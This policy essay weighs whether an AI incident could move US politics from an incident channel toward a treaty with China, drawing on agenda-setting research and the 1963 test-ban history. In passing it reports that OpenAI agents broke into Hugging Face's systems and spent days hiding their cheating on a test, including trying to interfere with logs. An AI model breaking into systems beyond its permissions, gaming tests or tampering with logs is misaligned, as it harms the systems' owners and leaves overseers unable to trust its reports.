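# Whether an AI crisis could shift US politics toward a treaty with China

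## What a treaty would require and why it has been out of reach

The United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and no binding agreement between them limits what either may build. American presidents and senators have so far refused such limits. Some people expect that to change only after a scare. They point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Could an AI incident similarly lead American politicians to accept limits on AI agreed with China?

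An AI crisis is an event in which AI systems cause serious harm, or come visibly close to it, and governments must respond quickly. A warning shot is an event that makes an extreme future danger vivid to the public and to officials without itself being a global catastrophe. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that recent incidents "are our warning shots", as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). The main one came in July, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) run by the developer OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A crisis need not be a warning shot. If a foreign government used AI to shut down American power stations, the public might become more afraid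 of that government but no more afraid of AI.

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that exceeds humans in most fields, but the Trump administration now uses nearly the same word for something much broader. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI"; Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the text. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which equates SI with whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so the term probably covers even spam filters. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, so the meaning may change again.

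The meaning of "superintelligence" varies by speaker, so the reader has to check each use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent uses "SI" to mean AI in general when he talks about a US–China dialogue. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who propose to ban superintelligence, use it to mean AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the summary of their bills in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

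### Five possible outcomes, from an alert line to a treaty

News reports call almost any arrangement with Beijing a deal. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, sorts American commitments to foreign governments into treaties, executive agreements and non-binding instruments. Non-binding instruments vary widely, and dividing them by how much each side takes on gives a scale of five outcomes. The point that policy reaches on this scale after a shock is a rough measure of how far the shock moved it.

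| Outcome | What it binds the United States to | Who must consent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert line | Warning the other side of serious incidents, usually as a political promise | The president | The US–China incident channel of September 2026 |
| Standing dialogue | Meeting and talking | The president | The US–China AI dialogue of September 2026 |
| Joint statement | Nothing in law; some moral and political weight | The president | The 2024 US–China statement on nuclear weapons and AI |
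| Executive agreement | Its terms, under international law | The president, alone or with a vote of both houses of Congress, depending on the subject | The 1972 interim agreement on strategic missiles |
| Treaty | Its terms, under international law; some provisions also have the force of a federal statute | The president and two thirds of the senators present | The 1963 test ban |

Presidents claim the power to set up an alert line, open a dialogue or sign a joint statement without asking Congress, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on that claim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Congress can demand a larger role, as it did when it required the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran for review, binding or not. Otherwise it has little control. Since September 2023 the executive branch has had to report significant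 non-binding instruments to Congress, but the requirement does not give Congress a vote, and Congress exempted instruments that rest on defence or intelligence powers.

Even these modest documents can be slow to get. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that this one sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Two years later Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement after their talks included it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, so it is less formal than the 2024 text.

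Most binding American commitments are executive agreements. Treaties account for less than 7 percent of the country's international agreements since the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the scholarship. Settling AI by executive agreement would be harder because arms control has traditionally gone to the Senate, which has said more than once, when approving earlier arms treaties, that it wants to keep it that way. Congress has also legislated on the point. *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, in govinfo's official text, bars anyone from using a statute to commit the country to limiting its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with a further act of Congress. The 1972 interim agreement took the second route, with both houses approving it as a five-year stopgap while negotiators worked on a permanent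 agreement.

It is unclear whether a cap on AI development would count as a limit on armaments, and courts have declined to set standards for which agreements must be treaties. A president could argue that a private company's training run is not a weapon. That argument would be awkward for Trump, who told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. The more American leaders describe AI as decisive for national power, the weaker their case for leaving the Senate out.

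If all 100 senators vote on a treaty, 67 must approve it, so 34 can block it. In September 2026, 17 senators, about a quarter of the votes a treaty could need, signed a letter asking Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on AI with China. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that all 17 were Democrats. More senators would presumably vote for a finished treaty than sign a letter, and Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026) reported that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, but a treaty would still need many Republican votes. It would also need a willing president, because only the president may negotiate treaties.

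Mulligan notes that many treaty provisions have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. A promise to restrain private developers looks like one of these, in which case the House of Representatives would have to approve the implementing law along with the Senate.

### The race argument, premise by premise

The main reason American politicians give for refusing limits on AI is that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down. People who make this race argument usually add that China would not slow down in return, and that Americans could not detect cheating if China promised to. They also assume, but state less often, that losing the lead would be worse than anything the technology itself is likely to do.

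A warning shot could most directly change that last premise, which Bessent has stated more bluntly than most. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and in September he claimed that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins (ChinaTechNews (2026), *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). Someone who watches an American company lose control of its agents has reason to rank the risks differently.

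But an incident can also reinforce the ranking. Bessent told CNBC in November that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. That claim is wrong about 2026, because some 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in four months earlier, according to testimony that Liu reported from the September hearing. Still, an official committed to the race would probably explain the next attack the same way, and would have a point if a Chinese model did cause it.

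An incident would do much less to weaken the claim that slowing down would lose the US its lead. That depends on how far behind Chinese developers are and how long the slowdown lasts, and people would learn neither from an accident. Trump said after the November summit that "We're leading in AI by a lot", and a country with a long lead can delay briefly without losing it. His administration has already accepted such delays. According to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, it kept two American models off the market in mid-2026 while it assessed their dangers, for weeks in the case of Anthropic's Fable. So Washington will slow a company down when it is worried enough, but it has not promised Beijing that it will.

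It is unclear whether China would slow down too. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said at the September hearing, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, found it odd to think that a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents run loose in its own economy. His argument applies even without an AI incident, but it only partly answers the question, because a government can tightly control AI at home and still race to build it. An accident in the United States would not settle the question, and Beijing might see it as American carelessness. An accident that hurt China, or both countries, would give Chinese leaders their own reason to want limits.

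Ernst was objecting to a pause by one side. Under a treaty, the United States would slow down only if China did too, so her objection applies only if one also assumes that China would sign and then cheat. The case for mutual limits therefore depends mostly on verification.

The sceptics' case is strongest on verification. Sullivan, who favours talks, concedes that counting missiles and warheads is one thing and counting algorithms "quite another", and that the same model can serve science and help kill people. A frightening incident would not make algorithms easier to count, and the July episode may even have made the problem look worse. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified that the OpenAI agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating on a test, including by trying to interfere with logs. If a company's own systems can try to hide their conduct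 from it, senators may reasonably wonder what a foreign inspector would find. A deal could limit something more tangible than behaviour, such as the computing power used to train a model, which the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill uses as its domestic threshold, but inspectors would still need access to measure it. An incident could lead senators to demand less certainty before they accept a deal, because imperfect inspection looks better when having no deal has become frightening.

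Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, shares Ernst's distrust of Beijing but said in July 2026 that a treaty with China may have to be "on the table". He expects China to exploit any American caution, and he concludes that Washington must either get an enforceable, verifiable treaty or disrupt China's ability to build AI, which he describes as "sub-threshold warfare". He calls making a treaty verifiable "very hard".

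### Why politicians have had little to gain

A politician could doubt the race argument and still see no political gain in opposing it. If losing to China means that nothing else matters, a concession to Beijing is easy to attack as weakness, and a politician who helps prevent a disaster has nothing to point to at the next election. Democrats feel this pressure too. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan told the September hearing that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Harris's remark attracted notice because he is a hawk, and a politician without that reputation would risk more by saying the same thing.

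Distrust of verification makes voting for a treaty riskier, because a senator who does so shares the blame if China cheats, or if enough people suspect that it has. The 17 Democrats seem to have understood this. In the letter in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they ask for "technological verification" of any agreed terms but don't explain how that would work.

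The companies also matter, although the public evidence of their influence is mostly circumstantial. Trump signed the renaming order hours after a White House lunch with nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders. The same day, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, six companies signed a safety accord that creates no enforceable federal requirements. The article also reports that the government depends on these firms to judge how dangerous their own systems are. After the November summit, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Some people in the industry have called for a pause, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Still, Sullivan observes that many competing private companies drive American development, so a deal with Beijing would have to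 bind firms that compete with one another as well as with China.

These obstacles make more limited agreements attractive. An incident channel, for example, needs no Senate vote and does not slow companies down. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump agreed to the channel in September while saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent made a similar distinction when he defended the November understanding on military decisions, telling CNBC that keeping a human involved had "nothing to do with competition".

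## How a sudden shock changes what voters and Congress will accept

For a frightening incident to carry Washington past an alert line and all the way to a treaty, five things have to happen:

1. The incident attracts the attention of the public and of lawmakers.
2. Americans see it as a danger they share with China, and not as a threat from China.
3. Someone has a workable proposal for a treaty.
4. The president and enough senators gain by backing it.
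5. China agrees before the moment passes.

A sudden shock draws attention, which is the effect people notice most. Political scientists have also studied most of the other links between a shock and what voters and Congress will accept, though usually one at a time and mostly in domestic policy.

### Attention comes quickly and the costs come later

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible, harmful event that puts a problem on the agenda of the public and lawmakers at once. Thomas Birkland, who has studied such events since the 1990s, adds that they are rare and that officials learn of them at about the same time as everyone else, so the people who normally manage an issue lose their head start. He also includes events that reveal a greater possible harm in the future, so a warning shot can be a focusing event even if it does little damage.

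Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated the agenda in their policy area. They could also prompt interest groups to mobilise, often to expand the issue or contain it. These findings are about what people discuss, and a subject can dominate discussion for months without a vote. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later review of the research, adds that the effects of focusing events vary over time and across policy domains. Evidence from domestic disasters and accidents is therefore a weak guide to AI, and a weaker one to relations with a rival power.

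Some harms are also easier to see than others. John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and found that crises moved transport policy more than health policy. A plane crash kills many people in one place, in public, while illness is mostly private. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers is closer to an illness in this respect, because the break-in may make headlines but can't be filmed.

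*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) argues that public attention to a problem does not last. It describes an "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem that experts have worried about for years suddenly alarms the public. People are at first confident that the country can fix it, but they lose interest once they learn what that would cost, while the problem is still largely unsolved. Downs, an economist, thought the cycle most likely where most people do not suffer from the problem and a majority or a powerful minority benefits from whatever causes it. Both are true of advanced AI so far. He also thought the problem had to be dull, which fits AI less well because rogue agents are more exciting than air pollution.

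Downs relied on his own impressions, mainly of environmental policy. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea by counting every change they could find in the structure of the federal government between March 1933 and July 1982. They found 2,071 changes, and treated the creation, replacement or abolition of an office as a sign of political interest in its subject. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Environmental changes were the most concentrated, with 67 percent in the 1970s.

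They also found that activity did not fall back to its earlier level after a peak. In five areas, including defence and international affairs, it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before. The figure is rough. Education, one of the five, has its highest share in the last decade of their table, so there is no later period to measure. Their data for the 1930s also cover only seven years, which makes the "before" period look quieter than it was. For defence and international affairs, the Cold War is a simpler explanation than any cycle of attention. Still, governments rarely go back to ignoring a subject after setting up an office for it.

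Peters and Hogwood noticed that Downs did not make clear whether people discover the costs before or after the government has acted. If they discover them afterwards, an agency with staff, a budget and clients already exists, and it doesn't close when interest drops. With an AI treaty, senators would hear about the costs before they voted. Opponents already talk about slower American companies and the risk of trusting Beijing, and would keep doing so until the vote. A scare could easily produce a new AI safety office but no treaty.

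### Politicians compete to define what happened

After a disaster, politicians argue about what it meant and whose fault it was. In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell call this a framing contest. Governments and their critics both try to escape blame, strengthen their own position and advance policies they already favoured. Boin and his colleagues looked in 15 cases for factors that might explain who comes out ahead, and they distinguished three positions that people take. Some play the event down as an unfortunate incident, some treat it as a threat against which the country must defend its existing arrangements, and others treat it as proof that those arrangements have failed.

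All three would be available after an AI incident. A company whose agents had escaped would have good reason to call it an unfortunate incident. An administration committed to the AI race would probably prefer to talk about a foreign threat, as Bessent already does. It may take weeks to establish which model did the damage and on whose instructions, but the explanations would start on the first day.

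Advocates of a treaty need the public to accept that existing arrangements have failed and that no American law would be enough. A failure at an American company is an argument for regulating American companies, which is roughly what followed the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. People will want an agreement with China only if they think the same kind of failure could start in a Chinese laboratory and hurt them.

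Boin and 't Hart (2022) returned to the subject after the COVID-19 pandemic in *From Crisis to Reform?* and warned against too much optimism about crises as a source of reform. They argue that some crises lead to reform but many do not, depending partly on the outcome of the contest over how to frame the crisis. The paper describes three typical framing scripts that researchers can look for in a case, but it gives no success rate usable as a probability.

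If people blame a foreign power, a rally effect may follow, in which support rises for the president and for firmness toward the rival during the crisis. The political scientist John Mueller studied the rise in presidential support in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970), using 24 years of Gallup polls. He counted only international events that directly involved the United States, and particularly the president, and that were specific, dramatic and sharply focused. Approval tended to rise for a while after these events, and it could rise even when the event went badly, as John F. Kennedy's did in 1961 after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs.

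Later researchers found weaker effects and disagreed about the cause. Bradley Lian and John Oneal, in *Presidents, the Use of Military Force, and Public Opinion* (1993), examined 102 American uses of force between 1950 and 1984 and found that the average change in the president's approval was zero. Richard Brody, in *Assessing the President* (1991), argued that rallies depend more on opposition leaders holding back criticism than on patriotism. If Brody is right, the size of a rally after an AI attack would depend on how much the opposing party's leaders criticized the president in the first week or two.

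An accident inside an American laboratory doesn't meet Mueller's first condition for a rally, that the event be international. So the president can expect no rally from the kind of incident Americans could most easily see as a danger shared with China. He might get one from an attack he could blame on Beijing, but then he would have more support and less reason to use it for a concession. He could still make one, since a president whom nobody thinks soft on China can sign agreements that others can't.

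### The proposal usually has to exist beforehand

Kingdon argued that an alarm leads to a law only when three things, which he called streams, come together. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes each stream. In the problem stream, policymakers recognise that something needs their attention, often because of a major event. In the policy stream, analysts and experts develop solutions. The politics stream includes elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, a policy window opens, and for a short period a large change can pass.

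Kingdon thought that solutions mostly come before the problems they are used to solve. Experts circulate proposals for years, and people he called policy entrepreneurs wait for a problem they can attach theirs to. When the policy window opens, there is little time to invent a solution. The proposals that survive are technically feasible and affordable, fit the values of people who work in the field, and have some chance of winning over the public and politicians. Brookings similarly describes the strongest proposals as "thoroughly thought out, technically viable, and easily implementable".

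Supporters of an AI treaty have only part of a proposal that could pass those tests. Negotiators could borrow the computing threshold in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill, but the 17 senators' letter left open how to verify compliance. Nobody has worked out a method of inspection, and public fear after a crisis would not solve that problem.

An incident channel requires so little of either country that it is more likely than a larger agreement to be approved when a crisis suddenly opens a policy window. Kingdon observed that a window can close because people feel they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have, so a small agreement signed in the first few weeks could end the pressure for a larger one. That doesn't always happen. In 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June and signed the test ban treaty in August.

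In *The Garbage Can Model and the Study of Policy Making* (1992), Gary Mucciaroni doubted that the streams are as separate as Kingdon suggested. Experts, for instance, write proposals they think politicians might accept, and politicians find a problem more urgent when someone has offered them an answer. This overlap changes how to calculate the odds of the whole chain of events from crisis to treaty.

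### What one senator stands to gain or lose

A treaty depends first on the president's own interests and then on the Senate, where 34 votes can stop it. A Republican senator from a state her party always wins might privately think a verified limit on AI would be sensible.

Before an incident, a member of Congress hears about AI treaties mostly from companies, colleagues and activists. Hardly any of her constituents ask about them, so she loses nothing by doing nothing. A shock makes the issue salient, meaning that ordinary voters care enough to notice what she does, and inaction starts to hurt her politically. The harm shrinks as voters stop noticing.

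A senator voting on a treaty with China has to think about blame. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators worry most about results that voters can both notice and trace to a particular vote. If she votes for the treaty and China cheats, voters could notice the cheating and trace it to her vote. If the Senate rejects the treaty and a disaster follows, she shares the blame with companies, presidents and the other senators. A warning shot raises the political risk of voting against the treaty, because people can now imagine the disaster, but voting for it probably remains riskier.

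Election results support the idea that preventing a disaster wins few votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although by its estimate a dollar of preparedness saved about 15 dollars of later damage. A treaty is a form of preparedness, but after a warning shot a senator can present it as a kind of relief, a response to what happened. This may be the most useful change a shock makes to her position, and it lasts only as long as people remember the incident.

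A safe seat makes a Republican senator less free to support a treaty with China. She has little to fear from Democrats but a good deal to fear from a primary challenger, who could simply say that she trusted Beijing. Timing helps some of her colleagues, since only about a third of the Senate faces voters every two years. A senator who won in November 2026 does not have to run again until 2032.

Donors may split over a treaty. Investors who expect to profit from the race will oppose a cap, but a company that already has to accept limits at home may prefer a treaty to American rules alone, because a treaty would limit its Chinese competitors too.

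A senator wary of a treaty could change her mind fastest if somebody more trusted on security supported it first. If a president of her own party submits the treaty, the president takes much of the blame for it. If senior officers testify that the country will be safe under its terms, she can quote them when a challenger calls her weak. The officers may want something in return, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff did in 1963. Party leaders can also protect her by supporting the treaty first, and because they decide when a vote takes place, they can spare members an awkward one.

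Senators tend to move in groups. If one party held 51 seats and all its members voted yes, a treaty would still need 16 votes from the other side, and those 16 senators would be watching the same president, the same generals and one another. A treaty with 60 votes could therefore reach the 67 it needs quite suddenly, or never get there.

### China has its own timetable

Kingdon's policy windows concern decisions within one country, but a treaty needs two governments to agree. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game in which leaders bargain abroad while keeping support at home. Each leader has a "win-set", the range of agreements that the people who must approve them at home would accept. A deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap.

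A shock in the United States could widen the American win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home, without changing China's. It might even encourage Beijing to hold out because, as Putnam pointed out, a wide win-set weakens a negotiator's position. A negotiator who visibly needs an agreement gets worse terms than one who can claim that his legislature will reject anything generous. Chinese officials would know from American news coverage that Washington was frightened, and could ask for concessions on other disputes that even a frightened Senate would refuse.

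Negotiation is also slow. Sullivan recalled that one sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year, which is discouraging if American attention lasts only months. Beijing would move faster if the incident scared Chinese leaders too, or if the two governments had settled most of the text beforehand.

### Multiplying the links

The chances in this table are invented, to show how the links combine. They are not estimates.

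| Link | Illustrative chance, if the links above it hold | Chance that the chain has held so far |
|---|---|---|
| The incident attracts attention | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Americans see a danger shared with China | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| A workable proposal exists | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| The president and enough senators gain by backing it | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| China agrees in time | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Each link has at least a 50 percent chance, but multiplying them gives a 6 percent chance of a treaty. Even if every link had a 90 percent chance, the result would be 59 percent. If the incident were certain to attract attention, the chance of a treaty would rise from 6 to 7.5 percent. If a workable proposal were certain to exist, it would double to 12 percent, and people can prepare a proposal before any incident occurs.

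Multiplying the five numbers is exact only if each is the chance of that link given that all the earlier ones have held. People usually estimate each link separately, asking how likely it is after a typical incident. These estimates can be multiplied only if the links are independent, which Mucciaroni's criticism gives reason to doubt. Depending on how the links are related, the same five numbers are consistent with a combined chance anywhere from zero to 0.5, the chance of the least likely link.

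Suppose that half of all incidents favour a deal, perhaps because they visibly harm both countries, and half do not. The chance for the attention link stays at 0.8 for both kinds. The chances for the other four links are 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 for the favourable kind, and 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 for the unfavourable kind. The averages are the same as in the table, but a favourable incident leads to a treaty 32 percent of the time and an unfavourable one 0.3 percent of the time. The overall chance is therefore 16 percent, nearly three times the first answer.

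Links can also work against each other. A foreign attack attracts more attention than a laboratory accident, but Americans are less likely to see it as a shared danger. Suppose attacks always get attention but have a 0.1 chance of looking like a shared danger, while accidents have a 0.6 chance of getting attention and a 0.9 chance of looking like a shared danger. If the two are equally common, the averages for those two links are again 0.8 and 0.5, but the chance that both hold falls from 0.40 to 0.32. With the other links as in the table, the chance of a treaty falls to just under 5 percent.

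Breaking a forecast into steps can make an outcome look less likely than it is, because there may be a way to skip one of the steps. The president might settle for an executive agreement, which both houses could approve by simple majorities, instead of a treaty that needs two thirds of the Senate. Or Chinese leaders might have a scare of their own and propose a draft agreement.

There could also be more than one incident. If five incidents each had an independent 6 percent chance of leading to a treaty, the chance of at least one treaty would be 27 percent. But the chances would not be independent, because the same obstacles could block a treaty each time. If the first incident didn't lead to a treaty because the president didn't want one or because nobody could verify one, the second probably wouldn't either, unless someone had removed that obstacle in the meantime.

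## From the Cuban missile crisis to the 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed four shocks. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and turned nuclear testing into a political issue. The Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in 1960, and the two countries confronted each other over Berlin in 1961. Both episodes damaged talks on a test ban. The Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962, and diplomats signed the treaty the following August. Using this precedent to support an AI deal with China requires explaining why the missile crisis helped when the spy plane and Berlin did not.

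### Fallout makes testing a political issue

The 1954 Bravo test, held in the Pacific on 28 February, was a focusing event in Birkland's sense. The weapon's makers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In a document published in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003), military analysts estimated that the fallout had made about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life. The fallout also reached the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation played a part in the death of one of its crew.

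It attracted attention but did not change American policy for four years. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested American weapons, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health. President Eisenhower complained that May that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He was interested in a halt to testing but reluctant to oppose the commission. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, proposed a standstill on testing in 1954, and countries without nuclear weapons kept pressing for one, according to Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022). Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, campaigned for a test ban in 1956 and lost.

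The deadlock broke in 1958, and fallout was only part of the reason. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower gave scientists a larger role in the White House. In March 1958, a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe told him that inspectors and monitoring stations could police a ban, and that one would leave the United States ahead in most kinds of nuclear weapon. At the end of that month, the Soviet Union announced that it had unilaterally stopped testing, which embarrassed Washington.

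Eisenhower, British prime minister Harold Macmillan and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then sent scientists to Geneva to work out whether they could detect cheating on a test ban. The scientists concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could pick up a test in the open air if its yield was at least one kiloton. Underground, they expected the network to catch nine out of ten tests of five kilotons or more. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year if the other two powers did the same. All three powers hurried to test what they could before the suspension began. In *Two faces of the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, Hamblin counts 72 American explosions and 34 Soviet ones, more than double the Soviet number from the year before. The moratorium lasted from November 1958 to September 1961.

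### Inspectors, a spy plane and Berlin

The negotiators who met in Geneva from October 1958 disagreed mainly about underground tests. Instruments in other countries can detect the debris and pressure waves from a test in the open air, but the tremor from a small underground test can look like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of any suspicious tremor. The Soviets thought the inspectors would be spies and at first insisted on what amounted to a veto over their visits. Their suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country.

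An American mistake made the dispute worse. In late 1958 Air Force analysts wrongly concluded that small earthquakes were much more common in the Soviet Union than the Geneva scientists had assumed, which would have meant many more tremors to check. Soviet scientists challenged the numbers, but the work was so secret that it took several years for anyone to find the error. In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, used the bad data when he warned the president that inspectors would need to examine about 1,715 tremors a year to have a real chance of catching small tests. Opponents of a ban also argued that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. The physicist Robert Bacher, who reviewed the idea, thought it impractical because hiding a ten-kiloton test would take a hole of about a million cubic metres, but he could not refute it.

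Eisenhower concluded that underground tests seemed impossible to control. In April 1959 he had already offered Khrushchev a way around the problem, a ban on atmospheric tests up to a height of 50 kilometres. The offer resembled a plan that John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had been urging on Eisenhower since January. McCone distrusted a full ban and liked this plan because it let American underground testing continue. The idea behind the 1963 treaty therefore came partly from him. Khrushchev rejected the offer and held out for a ban on all tests.

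By the spring of 1960 the two sides were close to a deal. They had agreed in outline to ban all but small underground tests, and to suspend those while scientists looked for better ways to detect them. Their leaders planned to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed. The U-2 affair was especially damaging because Khrushchev objected to inspectors on the grounds that they would spy, and it gave him fresh evidence that Americans were spying on his country. In July the Soviet negotiators offered three inspections a year, while the United States and Britain wanted 20.

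John F. Kennedy took office in 1961 committed to a test ban. He had supported one since 1956, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and had campaigned on it in 1960. In the summer of 1961 he and Khrushchev clashed over Khrushchev's threat to end Western occupation rights in West Berlin, and military leaders on both sides wanted to resume testing. The Soviet Union did so on 1 September. Two days later Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that each country would monitor from its own territory, without inspectors. Khrushchev refused. After the third Soviet test Kennedy ordered American underground tests, later explaining, "What choice did we have?" He resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962, and the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests that year, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2003).

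The Berlin crisis therefore led Kennedy to resume nuclear testing even though he wanted a ban. Research on rally effects would lead us to expect this from a confrontation with a rival, and the missile crisis was also such a confrontation.

In November 1961 Moscow offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater if all countries also stopped underground tests indefinitely while they developed a monitoring system. Washington and London refused to stop underground tests without monitoring. On 27 August 1962 they proposed two treaties. One would have banned all tests and left the number of inspections open. The other would have banned tests in the three environments where inspectors were not needed, and did not cover underground tests. The Soviet Union quickly rejected both. Seven weeks later Kennedy learned that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba.

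### Six months after Cuba without a deal

On 22 October 1962 Kennedy told Americans about the missiles, announced a naval blockade and demanded that Khrushchev remove them. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, remembered fearing that he "might never see another Saturday night" (quoted in Smith 2003, *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*).

Burr and Montford judge that the danger made both governments more interested in a test ban. Khrushchev made the first concession on 19 December, when he wrote to Kennedy that he would accept inspections in principle and suggested two or three a year. He claimed that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had told a Soviet diplomat in late October that two to four would be enough. Dean denied this, and his interpreter backed him. The American position was 8 to 10, down from 12 to 20.

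Talks in New York in January 1963 failed to close the gap. It was smaller than it looked, because Kennedy had authorised the head of his arms control agency, William Foster, to settle for five inspections, but the Soviet delegates would discuss only two or three. Even agreement on a number might not have been enough, because the two sides had not settled how the inspections would work. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection. Soviet security officers had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who was giving secrets to the West. Khrushchev also had Soviet weakness to hide, and later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position".

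Opinion in Washington was hardening too. Conservatives in both parties attacked Kennedy's inspection terms as too soft. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, argued that the United States could keep its lead only through "an energetic test program in all environments". McNamara answered such criticism by arguing that the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one. Six months after the Cuban crisis, the two governments were still deadlocked over inspections, as they had been before it.

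They made more progress in private. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, carried messages between Washington and Moscow and met Khrushchev several times. *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy* (Pietrobon, 2016) examines this unofficial diplomacy. Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev also wrote to one another secretly, and Khrushchev accepted an offer to send senior envoys to Moscow. On 10 June Kennedy announced the talks in a speech at American University in Washington. He called for easing the Cold War and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev called the speech the best by a president since Roosevelt.

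Ten days later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, American and Soviet negotiators agreed to set up a hotline between the two capitals. Messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, and the hotline fixed that problem. It required no inspectors and no Senate vote. Of the agreements made in 1963, it is the one most clearly due to the missile crisis, and it is also the smallest on the scale of outcomes from alert line to treaty.

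On 2 July, Khrushchev made a treaty possible by dropping his demand that a ban also cover underground tests. Speaking in East Berlin, he said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He also called for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance.

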